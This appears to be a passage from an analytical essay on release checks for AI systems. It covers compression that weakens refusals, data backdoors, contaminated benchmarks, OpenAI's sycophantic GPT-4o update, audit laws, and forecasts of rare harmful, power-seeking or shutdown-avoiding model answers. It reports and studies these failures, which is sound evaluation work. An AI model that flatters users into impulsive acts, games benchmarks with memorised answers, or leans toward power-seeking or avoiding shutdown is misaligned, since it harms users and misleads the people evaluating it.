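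Checking only the output quality of a compressed model can miss a serious loss of safety. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 versions of six small models, using the least compressed version of each as the baseline. In 10 of the versions, output quality held roughly steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a compressed version of Llama 3.2, the main quality score rose by 8 points while refusals fell by 68 percentage points.

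The results depended heavily on the compression method. The three mildest formats, which use roughly five to eight bits per number, produced none of these 10 cases and changed refusal rates by less than 3 points. Two popular 4-bit methods accounted for seven of the 10. Using an AI model to judge the answers is a weakness, but a stronger model that rejudged a sample did not overturn any of the hidden failures. The tested models had at most about 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to much larger ones.

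Fairness can deteriorate in the same way. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave three models 12,148 questions that did not contain enough information to answer. For instance, a question might mention an older and a younger person and ask which of them is forgetful. The right answer is always that nobody can tell. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers looked at the questions on which the original model had never chosen the stereotyped answer. They counted how many drew at least one stereotyped answer after compression:

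| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

This measure exaggerates the change somewhat, because one stereotyped answer in five is enough to count, and some questions moved in the other direction. Over all questions and models, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2% at 3 bits, a smaller but still substantial change. At 4 bits, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text worsened by only 3% to 4% for Qwen and Mistral, so a developer watching that measure could easily miss the new stereotypes.

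Compression can make a model more or less safe. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier research in which compression sometimes strengthened refusals, and in which moderate 4-bit compression preserved or improved trustworthiness. Because the effect is hard to predict, the release check has to come after compression, when a loss of safety is easy to detect.

### Unrepresentative and worn-out tests

The test itself can be faulty. Suresh and Guttag give the example of commercial facial-analysis programs that performed far worse on dark-skinned women. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% of the images in one common benchmark and 4.4% in another. A program that misjudged 30% of them and 1% of everyone else would still have been 97.7% accurate on the second benchmark. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru exposed the problem in 2018 by reporting results for each subgroup separately.

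A benchmark can also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automated tests that check whether a model's solution works. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

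Many of the tests in one coding benchmark were wrong. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Those flawed problems alone make up more than 16% of the benchmark. Some tests rejected working solutions because they required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned.

The second reason is that some of the material was in the models' training data. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions from memory.

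The two faults push scores in opposite directions, and either can let a model pass when it shouldn't. Memorized answers make a coding assistant look better than it is, which is a problem when a developer has to show that it is competent. Tests that reject correct solutions hide some of what a model can do, so they are the greater worry when the developer has to show that the model is *not* capable enough to be dangerous. This matters because OpenAI uses capability results in its decisions about safety and deployment.

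OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and found that it also had problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

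A release check cannot reveal a fault in the data or tests it relies on. Someone has to examine those separately, by reading the questions, checking the answers and counting who appears in the data.

### Prompts, thresholds and people

After a model passes evaluation, its operator can change what goes into it. To cut the cost of long prompts, for example, an operator might use a second network to condense the text into a shorter encoding before the model processes it. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) reports that one such method cut a Mistral model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 62.8% to 10.9%. Another method, tested on a different version of Mistral, cut the rate from 20.5% to 9.0%. The models still rarely refused safe requests, so ordinary users would not have noticed a problem. A release check can find this fault only if it tests the whole system,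 including any step that alters the prompt before it reaches the model.

An operator can also change how the output is used. Many models produce a score, and someone else chooses the threshold that turns it into a decision. For example, the lender's model might give each applicant a score out of 100, and the lender might refuse anyone below 80. Among 1,000 creditworthy men and 1,000 creditworthy women, 100 men and 115 women fall below that line, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. If the lender raises the threshold to 85 during a recession, 200 of the men and 260 of the women fall below it. The gap is then 6 percentage points, twice the limit, even though the model is the same. The specification should therefore state the threshold, and the system should be checked again whenever the threshold changes.

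Finally, people decide what to do with a model's output, and they may not correct its mistakes. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th percentiles case by case. The doctors had information about each patient and could have favored those who were sicker than their scores implied.

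Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the program. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%. Human review did little to correct the model's bias, and the hospital could not have learned this by testing the model alone.

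People may also use a model for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Suresh and Guttag note that courts have used predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend to help decide how long a sentence should be. A developer would have to observe real users in a trial to find such problems before release. Other problems appear only after release, for instance when the applicants change.

### Detecting a fault and finding its source

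A release check can block a faulty model without revealing what went wrong, which the team needs to know to repair it. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical models that both work badly for women. One misses women's heart attacks because its training data contain too few examples, and it improves when the researcher adds more. The other underrates women who apply for jobs because it was trained on ratings by biased managers, so collecting more of the same ratings does not help.

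Both models would fail a check for the same reason, too large a gap between men and women. Ashmore and colleagues say that a team whose model fails verification should return to the data or to model training, depending on the result. But the team can't determine which from a "fail" alone, and because the held-out data should reveal as little as possible, the team has to use other data to find the cause.

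Black and colleagues tested how well people with technical training could trace harms to their sources. They studied 37 students in a graduate course, all with at least one previous class in machine learning. After a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage can cause harm, the students formed small groups and chose a field, such as lending or child welfare. They then had 30 minutes to discuss a harm, its likely sources and possible remedies.

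The groups struggled to connect harms to their causes and remedies. The child welfare group suggested that a model harmed Black families because the data recorded race in only three categories (White, Black and Other), but Black and colleagues saw no plausible way for this to cause the harm. The group's remedy was to choose the training examples at random. Students working on lending blamed developers' biases, and several groups simply blamed "biased data" and asked for more comprehensive data.

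A professional team should do better than the students, who had half an hour and no model or dataset to investigate. Obermeyer and colleagues found the source of the failure they studied, but they had the model's inputs, its predictions, the quantity it was trained to predict and the patients' later health. Outside investigators rarely have all of these. The Upstart investigators had access to a model and still needed a long search, which covered only one possible source, the choice of inputs.

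Research offers limited help. Of about 1,000 papers on fairness that Black and colleagues collected, only about 300 dealt with a specific cause of unfairness at some stage of the work. Most of those concerned modeling, and far fewer concerned the choice of problem or what happens after deployment. Kim and colleagues have assessors interview the people responsible for each stage as well as examine the results. This approach could have led someone to question the use of cost as a stand-in for health. Kim and colleagues do not claim to show which decision caused which outcome.

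The table below shows whether the test would detect each kind of fault. Where the answer is "yes", the team would still have to find the fault's source.

| Where the fault enters | Example | Would a test of the finished model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of what to predict | Health costs stand in for health needs | Only if the specification concerns the real goal and testers have data on it |
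| Too few examples of a group | Few ImageNet pictures from China or India | Yes, if testers have enough cases and count each group separately |
| Wrong labels | Mislabeled internet traffic | Not if the test data have the same errors |
| Tampered data | A backdoor that appears once clean data are added | Only if testers use the trigger or something close to it |
| Objectives and inputs | Upstart's use of education data | Yes, if the specification covers the resulting gap |
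| Compression | Refusals fall while writing quality holds steady | Yes, if testers use the compressed version |
| Test data and benchmarks | Face benchmarks; SWE-bench Verified | No; someone must examine the test itself |
| Changed prompts | Condensed prompts weaken refusals | Only if testers run the whole system |
| Decision threshold | A lender raises its minimum score | Only at the thresholds tested |
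| Human use of outputs | Doctors barely correct biased scores | No; this takes a trial with real users |

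## The argument for checking between evaluation and release

Many of the faults described so far are visible in a finished system if testers look in the right place, so a release check has something to find. But a developer could also look for faults earlier, by testing the parts as it builds them, or later, by watching the system in use. The case for placing the check between evaluation and release rests on six premises:

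1. Only the finished system shows how separate faults combine.
2. Evaluation produces scores, and scores need a decision rule, applied by someone other than the builder.
3. Refusing to release a faulty system prevents harm that nobody can undo later.
4. The check is reliable enough. It stops most faulty systems and few acceptable ones.
5. Little serious harm occurs before release.
6. The system stays the same after the check.

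The first three explain why the check belongs at this point. If testing the parts were enough, a developer could check sooner and more cheaply. If scores were enough to show that a system is safe and fair, evaluation alone would be sufficient. If a developer could undo any harm after release, it could rely on monitoring. The other three, tested in the following sections, concern whether the check works and whether harm can occur despite it.

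### Fair parts that are unfair together

Suppose an employer and a furniture shop both want the only advertising space on a web page, and each decides whether to bid for a given visitor. Dwork and Ilvento proved in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that the page can treat visitors unfairly even if both advertisers choose fairly.

Their main definition of fairness concerns individuals. Two people who are similar for some purpose should have similar chances of a good outcome. Let D(u, v) be the difference between two people, u and v, for that purpose, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let p(u) and p(v) be their chances. Fairness requires

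|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v).

If two visitors are equally qualified for a job, the difference between them is 0, so they must have the same chance of seeing the advertisement.

Now suppose that Ana and Ben are equally qualified, and the employer bids for each of them with a probability of 80%. The shop bids for Ana with a probability of 50% and for Ben with a probability of 10%, because Ana is much more likely to buy furniture. Each company's bidding is fair by the measure that suits its own product. But the shop pays more, so it wins whenever both bid. Ben therefore sees the job advertisement with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and Ana with a probability of only 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

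Dwork and Ilvento show that such a pair of bidding rules exists for practically any two purposes, however the page chooses between competing bids. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, but Dwork and Ilvento expect it to be common. They cite an observational study in which advertising meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because demand for some groups' attention was high. Parts that look unfair separately can also make up a fair system, so a developer that tests only the parts may reject a fair system or clear an unfair one.

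This supports testing the whole system, but the word "only" in the first premise is too strong, because some combinations are fair by design. Dwork and Ilvento describe a method in which the page first picks one advertiser at random, without looking at the visitor, and then lets that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement. If the page picks each advertiser half the time, Ana and Ben each have a 40% chance of seeing the job advertisement. As long as each advertiser's own rule is fair, the combination is also fair, and nobody has to test it. The drawback is that the space stays empty more often.

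Testing only the finished system may also be too narrow. The employer could examine its own bidding software thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the unfairness comes from another company's bids. Only the operator of the page could see both companies' bids.

Lending has a version of the same problem, because an applicant usually needs only one lender to say yes. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of approval, while half of group A has a 100% chance and the other half has a 50% chance, which also averages 75%. If everyone applies to two such lenders, 1 − 0.25² = 93.75% of group B gets at least one approval. In group A, the figure is 100% for the first half and 1 − 0.5² = 75% for the second, an average of 87.5%. Each lender approves both groups at the same rate, but the share of people who can get credit differs by 6.25 percentage points. Dwork and Ilvento treat this example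 as something of a technicality, because individual chances have moved closer together, from a range of 50% to 100% in group A to a range of 75% to 100%. Still, a lender that promised equal access to credit could not tell from its own release check whether applicants got it.

Closing the gap between men and women can hide a gap that remains for mothers. Suppose the employer notices that its job ad reaches too few women and bids more for all of them. If the furniture shop bids very high for new mothers, the employer's extra money goes to showing the ad to women without children. The figures for men and women now match, but mothers still do not see the ad. An employer often cannot lawfully collect data on who is a parent, so its release check would pass.

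### Good scores and uneasy testers

An update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, shows how changes combine and how a developer can misread its own tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This worried OpenAI because many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

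OpenAI had developed several changes separately, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial. One change added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The system message, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's, may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the system message used at launch had unintended effects. Testing each change alone would have missed their combined effect.

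The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review, which had four main parts:

- Offline evaluations measured its abilities in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, along with its personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests used for deployment decisions tracked sycophancy.
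- Experts spent time talking to the model. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, but some were concerned about its tone, and some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off.
- A small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. They seemed to like it.

OpenAI chose to release the update based on the numbers, despite its testers' unease, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call." The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something had gone wrong, and late that night the company changed the system message to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

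The case supports half of the second premise. OpenAI already had a written requirement discouraging sycophancy in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. But it had no test for that requirement and no rule about what to do when experts disagreed with the scores. Without such a rule, the decision depended on which evidence seemed most persuasive just before launch, which favored thousands of clicks over experts' vague feelings.

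But a decision rule helps only if it covers the right evidence. OpenAI would still have released this model under a rule that required only that it pass every blocking evaluation. Letting testers' unresolved concerns block a launch would probably have stopped it, though this would also stop some good models whose tone a tester disliked. OpenAI adopted something close to this stricter rule, committing to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch even when the only evidence is qualitative. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process.

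The case offers less evidence about who should apply the rule. An outside reviewer with the same results would have seen the same good scores, and the people who sensed a problem worked for OpenAI. The argument for an outsider is about incentives. A company that has spent months on an update has a reason to believe the favorable evidence, and it may bear only a small part of the harm if it is wrong. A reviewer who gains nothing from the launch can weigh the same doubts differently. A separate team inside the company could provide some of this independence, as banks' model validators do, so the premise does not require a government inspector.

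The A/B test was also a small release, since its users were outside the development team. OpenAI could collect that evidence only by exposing some people to the model first. A release check that requires evidence from real users has to allow a limited release like this, with fewer people and a quick way to stop.

### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its update in about a day because it *hosts* its models. Users send their questions to the company's computers and never hold a copy of the model, so the company can add a filter, change the model's instructions or switch back to an earlier version for everyone at once.

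The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, and anyone can download and run them. If someone later finds a serious fault, the developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to stop using the old one, but it cannot delete their copies or see how they use them. Users can also fine-tune a copy to remove its safeguards. Open weights have advantages, including privacy and independent research, but publishing them is practically irreversible, so the third premise is close to fact for these models.

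*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the EU AI Act, bans certain AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, covers systems intended for that purpose. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly make such material if their providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A provider that keeps control of its system, for instance through a web interface, may have to follow up cases of misuse. When users get around the safeguards, the correction expected of the provider depends on how it released the system, and the regulation gives open-source releases as an example. The safeguards in place at release matter more when the provider can correct less afterwards.

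Recalling a hosted model does not necessarily undo its effects either. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, but that could not undo the decision of any user who had already quit a job or broken with a relative on the model's encouragement. A lender can replace a biased model in an afternoon, but the people it refused may already have lost the house they wanted to buy. Hosting limits how many people a fault reaches, but the harm to those people may still be permanent.

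Even for open-weight models, withholding a model prevents little additional harm if another developer has already published an equally capable one with the same weakness. The benefit of refusing release depends on what people could do without the model, and that can change within months.

### When the check is worth its cost

A check stops bad models but also delays good ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on a few quantities, and an invented example shows how they interact.

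Suppose that 10% of the models that reach the check are faulty and that the check catches 70% of those. The remaining 30% are false clearances, faulty models that pass. Releasing a faulty model costs society 100 units. Checking any model causes a delay that costs 1. The check also holds up 5% of the good models, and each of these false rejections costs 10. For an average model, the gain is

0.10 × 0.70 × 100 = 7,

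and the cost is

1 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.45.

The check would be worth having even if it caught only 15% of faulty models, because the gain would then be 1.5.

This assumes that a released fault does all of its harm. Usually somebody notices and stops it. Let s be the share of the harm that occurs before monitoring puts an end to it. The check now prevents only that share, so the gain falls to 7s, and the check pays only if 7s is greater than 1.45, or s is greater than about 0.21. In general, it pays when

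p × c × H × s > d + (1 − p) × r × h,

where p is the share of models that are faulty, c the share of those that the check catches, H the harm from a faulty release, d the cost of delay, r the share of good models that the check rejects, and h the cost of each such rejection.

| Situation | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops the fault (s = 1) | 7.00 | 1.45 | +5.55 |
| Monitoring stops it after half the harm | 3.50 | 1.45 | +2.05 |
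| Monitoring stops it after 7% of the harm | 0.49 | 1.45 | −0.96 |
| Nobody stops it, but only 2% of models are faulty | 1.40 | 1.49 | −0.09 |

Open-weight models belong in or near the first row. A lender might be close to the second. If it keeps a model for three years and needs a year of repayments to notice that it is lending to people who cannot afford the loans, s is at least a third and the gain is at least 2.3.

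The third row roughly fits the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had released five major updates in the year since the model's launch, or about one every ten weeks. If the fault would otherwise have lasted until the next update, and the harm was the same every day, stopping it after five days left about 7% of the harm. On these numbers, a separate check would not have been worthwhile. But OpenAI was already testing the model and could have run a sycophancy test alongside the other tests without extra delay. The only loss would then be the 0.45 from false rejections, the break-even point would fall to about 6%, and the test would be barely worth running.

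The share s has to describe the faults that the check would catch, which may not be typical. If testers find the same obvious problems as monitoring, the check saves only a few days of harm. The check is most useful for faults that testers can find but users can't, such as a gap in refusals that no individual applicant can see.

Averages can also hide very rare, very serious faults. If one model in a thousand has a fault that would cost 10,000, the gain is 0.001 × 0.70 × 10,000 = 7, the same as before. But a developer that checked a thousand models would expect to catch fewer than one such fault, so it could not learn from experience whether the check works. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities for the most capable models, and people who disagree about whether to delay releasing these models often disagree about H.

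The calculation also shows why developers and the public may want different rules. It includes everyone's costs, but a developer bears the costs of delay and false rejections itself, while much of the harm from a faulty release falls on other people. If the developer bears a tenth of that harm, it gains 0.7 from the check but still loses 1.45, so it would rationally skip a check with a net value of 5.55 to society. This is the main reason to have someone other than the developer run the check or make the developer pay for skipping it.

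### How laws use this position

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a release check. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market or into use. High-risk systems include models used to assess people's creditworthiness, and a bank that builds such a model for its own use counts as a provider.

These rules were to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's amending regulation postponed them. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), they now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to high-risk systems embedded in products from August 2, 2028. The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were behind schedule.

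A stand-alone system already in use on the starting date is generally exempt from the requirements unless its design later changes significantly. A lender that introduces a model in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without the assessment. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The Act also leaves the assessment to the provider for most stand-alone uses, including lending. Among stand-alone systems, it allows outside assessors to be authorized only for biometric ones that identify people remotely, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. A lender's conformity assessment therefore has a decision rule but no independent person to apply it, although the authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines. General-purpose models have separate obligations under the Act, which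 do not include a conformity assessment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses the most serious risks from the largest general-purpose models. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarizing those assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which makes it costly for a company to ignore its own framework. But the company chooses the thresholds, and no official has to approve the release, so a developer can comply fully even if its thresholds are lax.

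US federal policy lets the government review some models before release but not block their release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes its main elements as classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a period of government review before release. The review can last up to 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier draft, and the benchmark determines which models qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Developers take part voluntarily, under a framework that the order gave federal agencies until August 1, 2026 to design (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026).

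The order's forerunners were agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that the agreements made no provision for informing the public about the tests and did not include every leading company.

Participation in the new framework is optional. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that rules out using the framework to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order voluntary review* objects that a company can opt out if it is in a hurry or sees review as a commercial disadvantage. Developers that take part may learn of a dangerous ability in time to add safeguards, and the government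 may get time to repair vulnerable computer systems. These benefits come from better information, and the developer still decides whether to release the model.

### The danger of paperwork

Even a mandatory check can become paperwork that companies file and nobody uses. New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied example. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool.

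In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these documents as a job seeker would. Among 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice. The low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or has done an audit and kept the result private.

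An employer with a bad audit result may also be safer hiding it than publishing it. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines for one continuing violation could reach $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more.

The published audits have problems of their own. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find for *Auditing the Audits*. Such audits report an *impact ratio*, the rate at which a tool advances one group divided by the rate for the group it advances at the highest rate. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators often treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In the New York sample, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below that level. The law lets employers keep using such tools because it requires them to report the ratios but sets no minimum.

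The reported ratios are not always meaningful. Some auditors used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator, which can't be used to assess the tool. The law also lets employers share data, so an employer can post an audit that uses data from few or none of its own applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.

Missing data can change an audit's result substantially. Suppose a tool advances 90 of the 200 applicants known to be women, or 45%, and 50% of the men. The reported ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women is 90 out of 250, or 36%, and the ratio is 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case calculation for the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been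 below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

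The city has since promised to improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division at the responsible agency, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. More inspectors should help with employers who ignore the law, but inspectors cannot act against a biased tool under Local Law 144 if the employer using it has published the required audit, because the law sets no minimum ratio.

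Defenders of release checks can fairly reply that New York never had a release check. Its law requires a measurement but sets no threshold, requires no decision, and lets the regulated companies choose whether to take part. The second premise is supposed to close those gaps. A law could set a minimum ratio, specify which data count and how to treat missing records, and give someone the power to suspend a tool that fails. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. Each audit would identify the version of the tool, and employers could no longer overwrite last year's audit with this year's.

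The reply is persuasive about what New York left out, but a threshold would also put pressure on auditors. One auditor in the study did state whether tools "passed" various standards, even in audits where demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm that recorded a failure. Auditors have a reason to pass a tool when their customers need a pass, and a legal minimum would make the pass more valuable. The rules on data and the power to inspect therefore matter at least as much as the threshold.

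The EU AI Act has a similar weak point, because a provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk and is exempt. Unlike a New York employer, the provider has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, though the 2026 amendments reduced the information it must enter. National authorities looking for companies that misuse the exemption could at least start from the database and ask to see the providers' reasons.

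## How far a pass can be trusted

Even with a strict threshold and an honest auditor, a faulty system can pass. Testers may run too few trials to see a rare failure, or use several tests that all miss the same fault. A language model may behave better because it recognizes a test, and a company in a hurry may cut the testing short. Each of these problems weakens the fourth premise, that the check stops most faulty systems and few acceptable ones.

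### Rare failures and small samples

Suppose a developer sends a language model 10,000 requests and gets no harmful answers. The model may still fail occasionally. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of N clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If a model completes a set of independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 10,000 trials the limit is 0.03%, and a model with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in 10 million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the developer would need 3 million trials without a failure.

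Whether 3,000 failures are tolerable depends on how harmful each one is. Rude answers from a chatbot would be a nuisance, but working recipes for a nerve agent would be a catastrophe. This problem is less serious for a lender, because its requirement concerns wrongful refusal rates of around 10%, and a few thousand applicants are enough to estimate those.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of the same question provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent trials. In real use, people who want a harmful answer will look for requests that the testers did not think of.

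### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information out of a small test. A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. But each request has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the bad behavior, which can be above zero even if the model refuses in every trial. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same request. If the bad behavior is producing a particular harmful sentence, they can calculate the probability directly from those the model gives to each word in the sentence.

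The forecast is based on the most dangerous requests. Let Q(n) be defined so that only one request in n has an elicitation probability of Q(n) or higher. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extrapolate to the number of requests they expect in use.

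For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst request in 10,000 should succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer that had tested 1,000 requests once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

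In the main experiments, the researchers generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they falsely reassure the developer. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests.

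The method also worked for behavior nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as ones making the model a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

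These forecasts were for 2024 versions of Claude and covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, while a popular model receives billions. Jones and colleagues also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, so the results do not show what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt. A low forecast does not prove that a model is safe under those conditions, but a high one is a good reason to hold the model back.

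### Tests that miss the same faults

Developers usually run many tests, but this helps only if the tests miss different faults. Suppose each test misses 30% of faulty models. If the misses are independent, a faulty model has a 0.3⁸ chance, or about 0.007%, of passing eight tests. But if all eight use similar questions, a fault that gets past one will probably get past the others too.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates how much this matters. The paper's model has a pool of 1,000 faulty candidates and 10 acceptable ones. Each test passes a faulty candidate 30% of the time and fails an acceptable one 5% of the time. The goal is 99% reliability, meaning that 99% of the candidates that clear the check are acceptable.

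If there are 1,000 faulty candidates and 10 acceptable ones, and each test passes 30% of faulty candidates and 95% of acceptable ones, requiring candidates to pass eight independent tests lets through an average of 1,000 × 0.3⁸ ≈ 0.07 faulty candidates and 10 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 6.6 acceptable ones. Just over 99% of the candidates that pass are then acceptable. With seven tests, the figure would be 97%.

To make the tests err together, Pollanen gives each candidate a hidden score on each test:

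S = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε.

Both θ and ε come from a standard bell curve. The candidate keeps the same θ for every test but gets a new ε each time, and it passes a test if S is above a threshold. For a faulty candidate, a high θ means that the fault is hard for this whole set of tests to detect. The *latent correlation* ρ sets how much θ affects S. At 0 the tests are independent, and at 1 they all give the same result.

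| Latent correlation | Tests needed for 99% reliability | Share of acceptable models that pass them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

The numbers climb steeply because the first few tests remove the faulty candidates that are easy to catch. The faulty candidates that remain have a high θ and pass most further tests, while each added test rejects a few more acceptable candidates. Pollanen proves that a pass-all rule can reach any reliability below 100% with enough tests, but that the share of acceptable models it keeps falls toward zero.

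When tests are independent, a more lenient rule can avoid rejecting so many acceptable models. Requiring 15 passes out of 20 gives 99% reliability and keeps nearly every acceptable model, whereas requiring all 20 keeps only 36% of them. But if the tests have a latent correlation of 0.3, passing all 20 gives only 86% reliability. The lenient rule also makes sense only when all the tests measure the same requirement, because passing 19 tests of other requirements does not make up for helping someone build a bomb.

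Pollanen calculated these figures from assumed error rates, not from measurements of real tests. Pollanen also assumed that every test has the same error rates and that a single hidden factor explains why their errors are correlated. Real tests may fall into several groups that miss different kinds of problems. The latent correlation is not the same as the correlation between published benchmark scores, which can be high simply because some models are better than others at everything.

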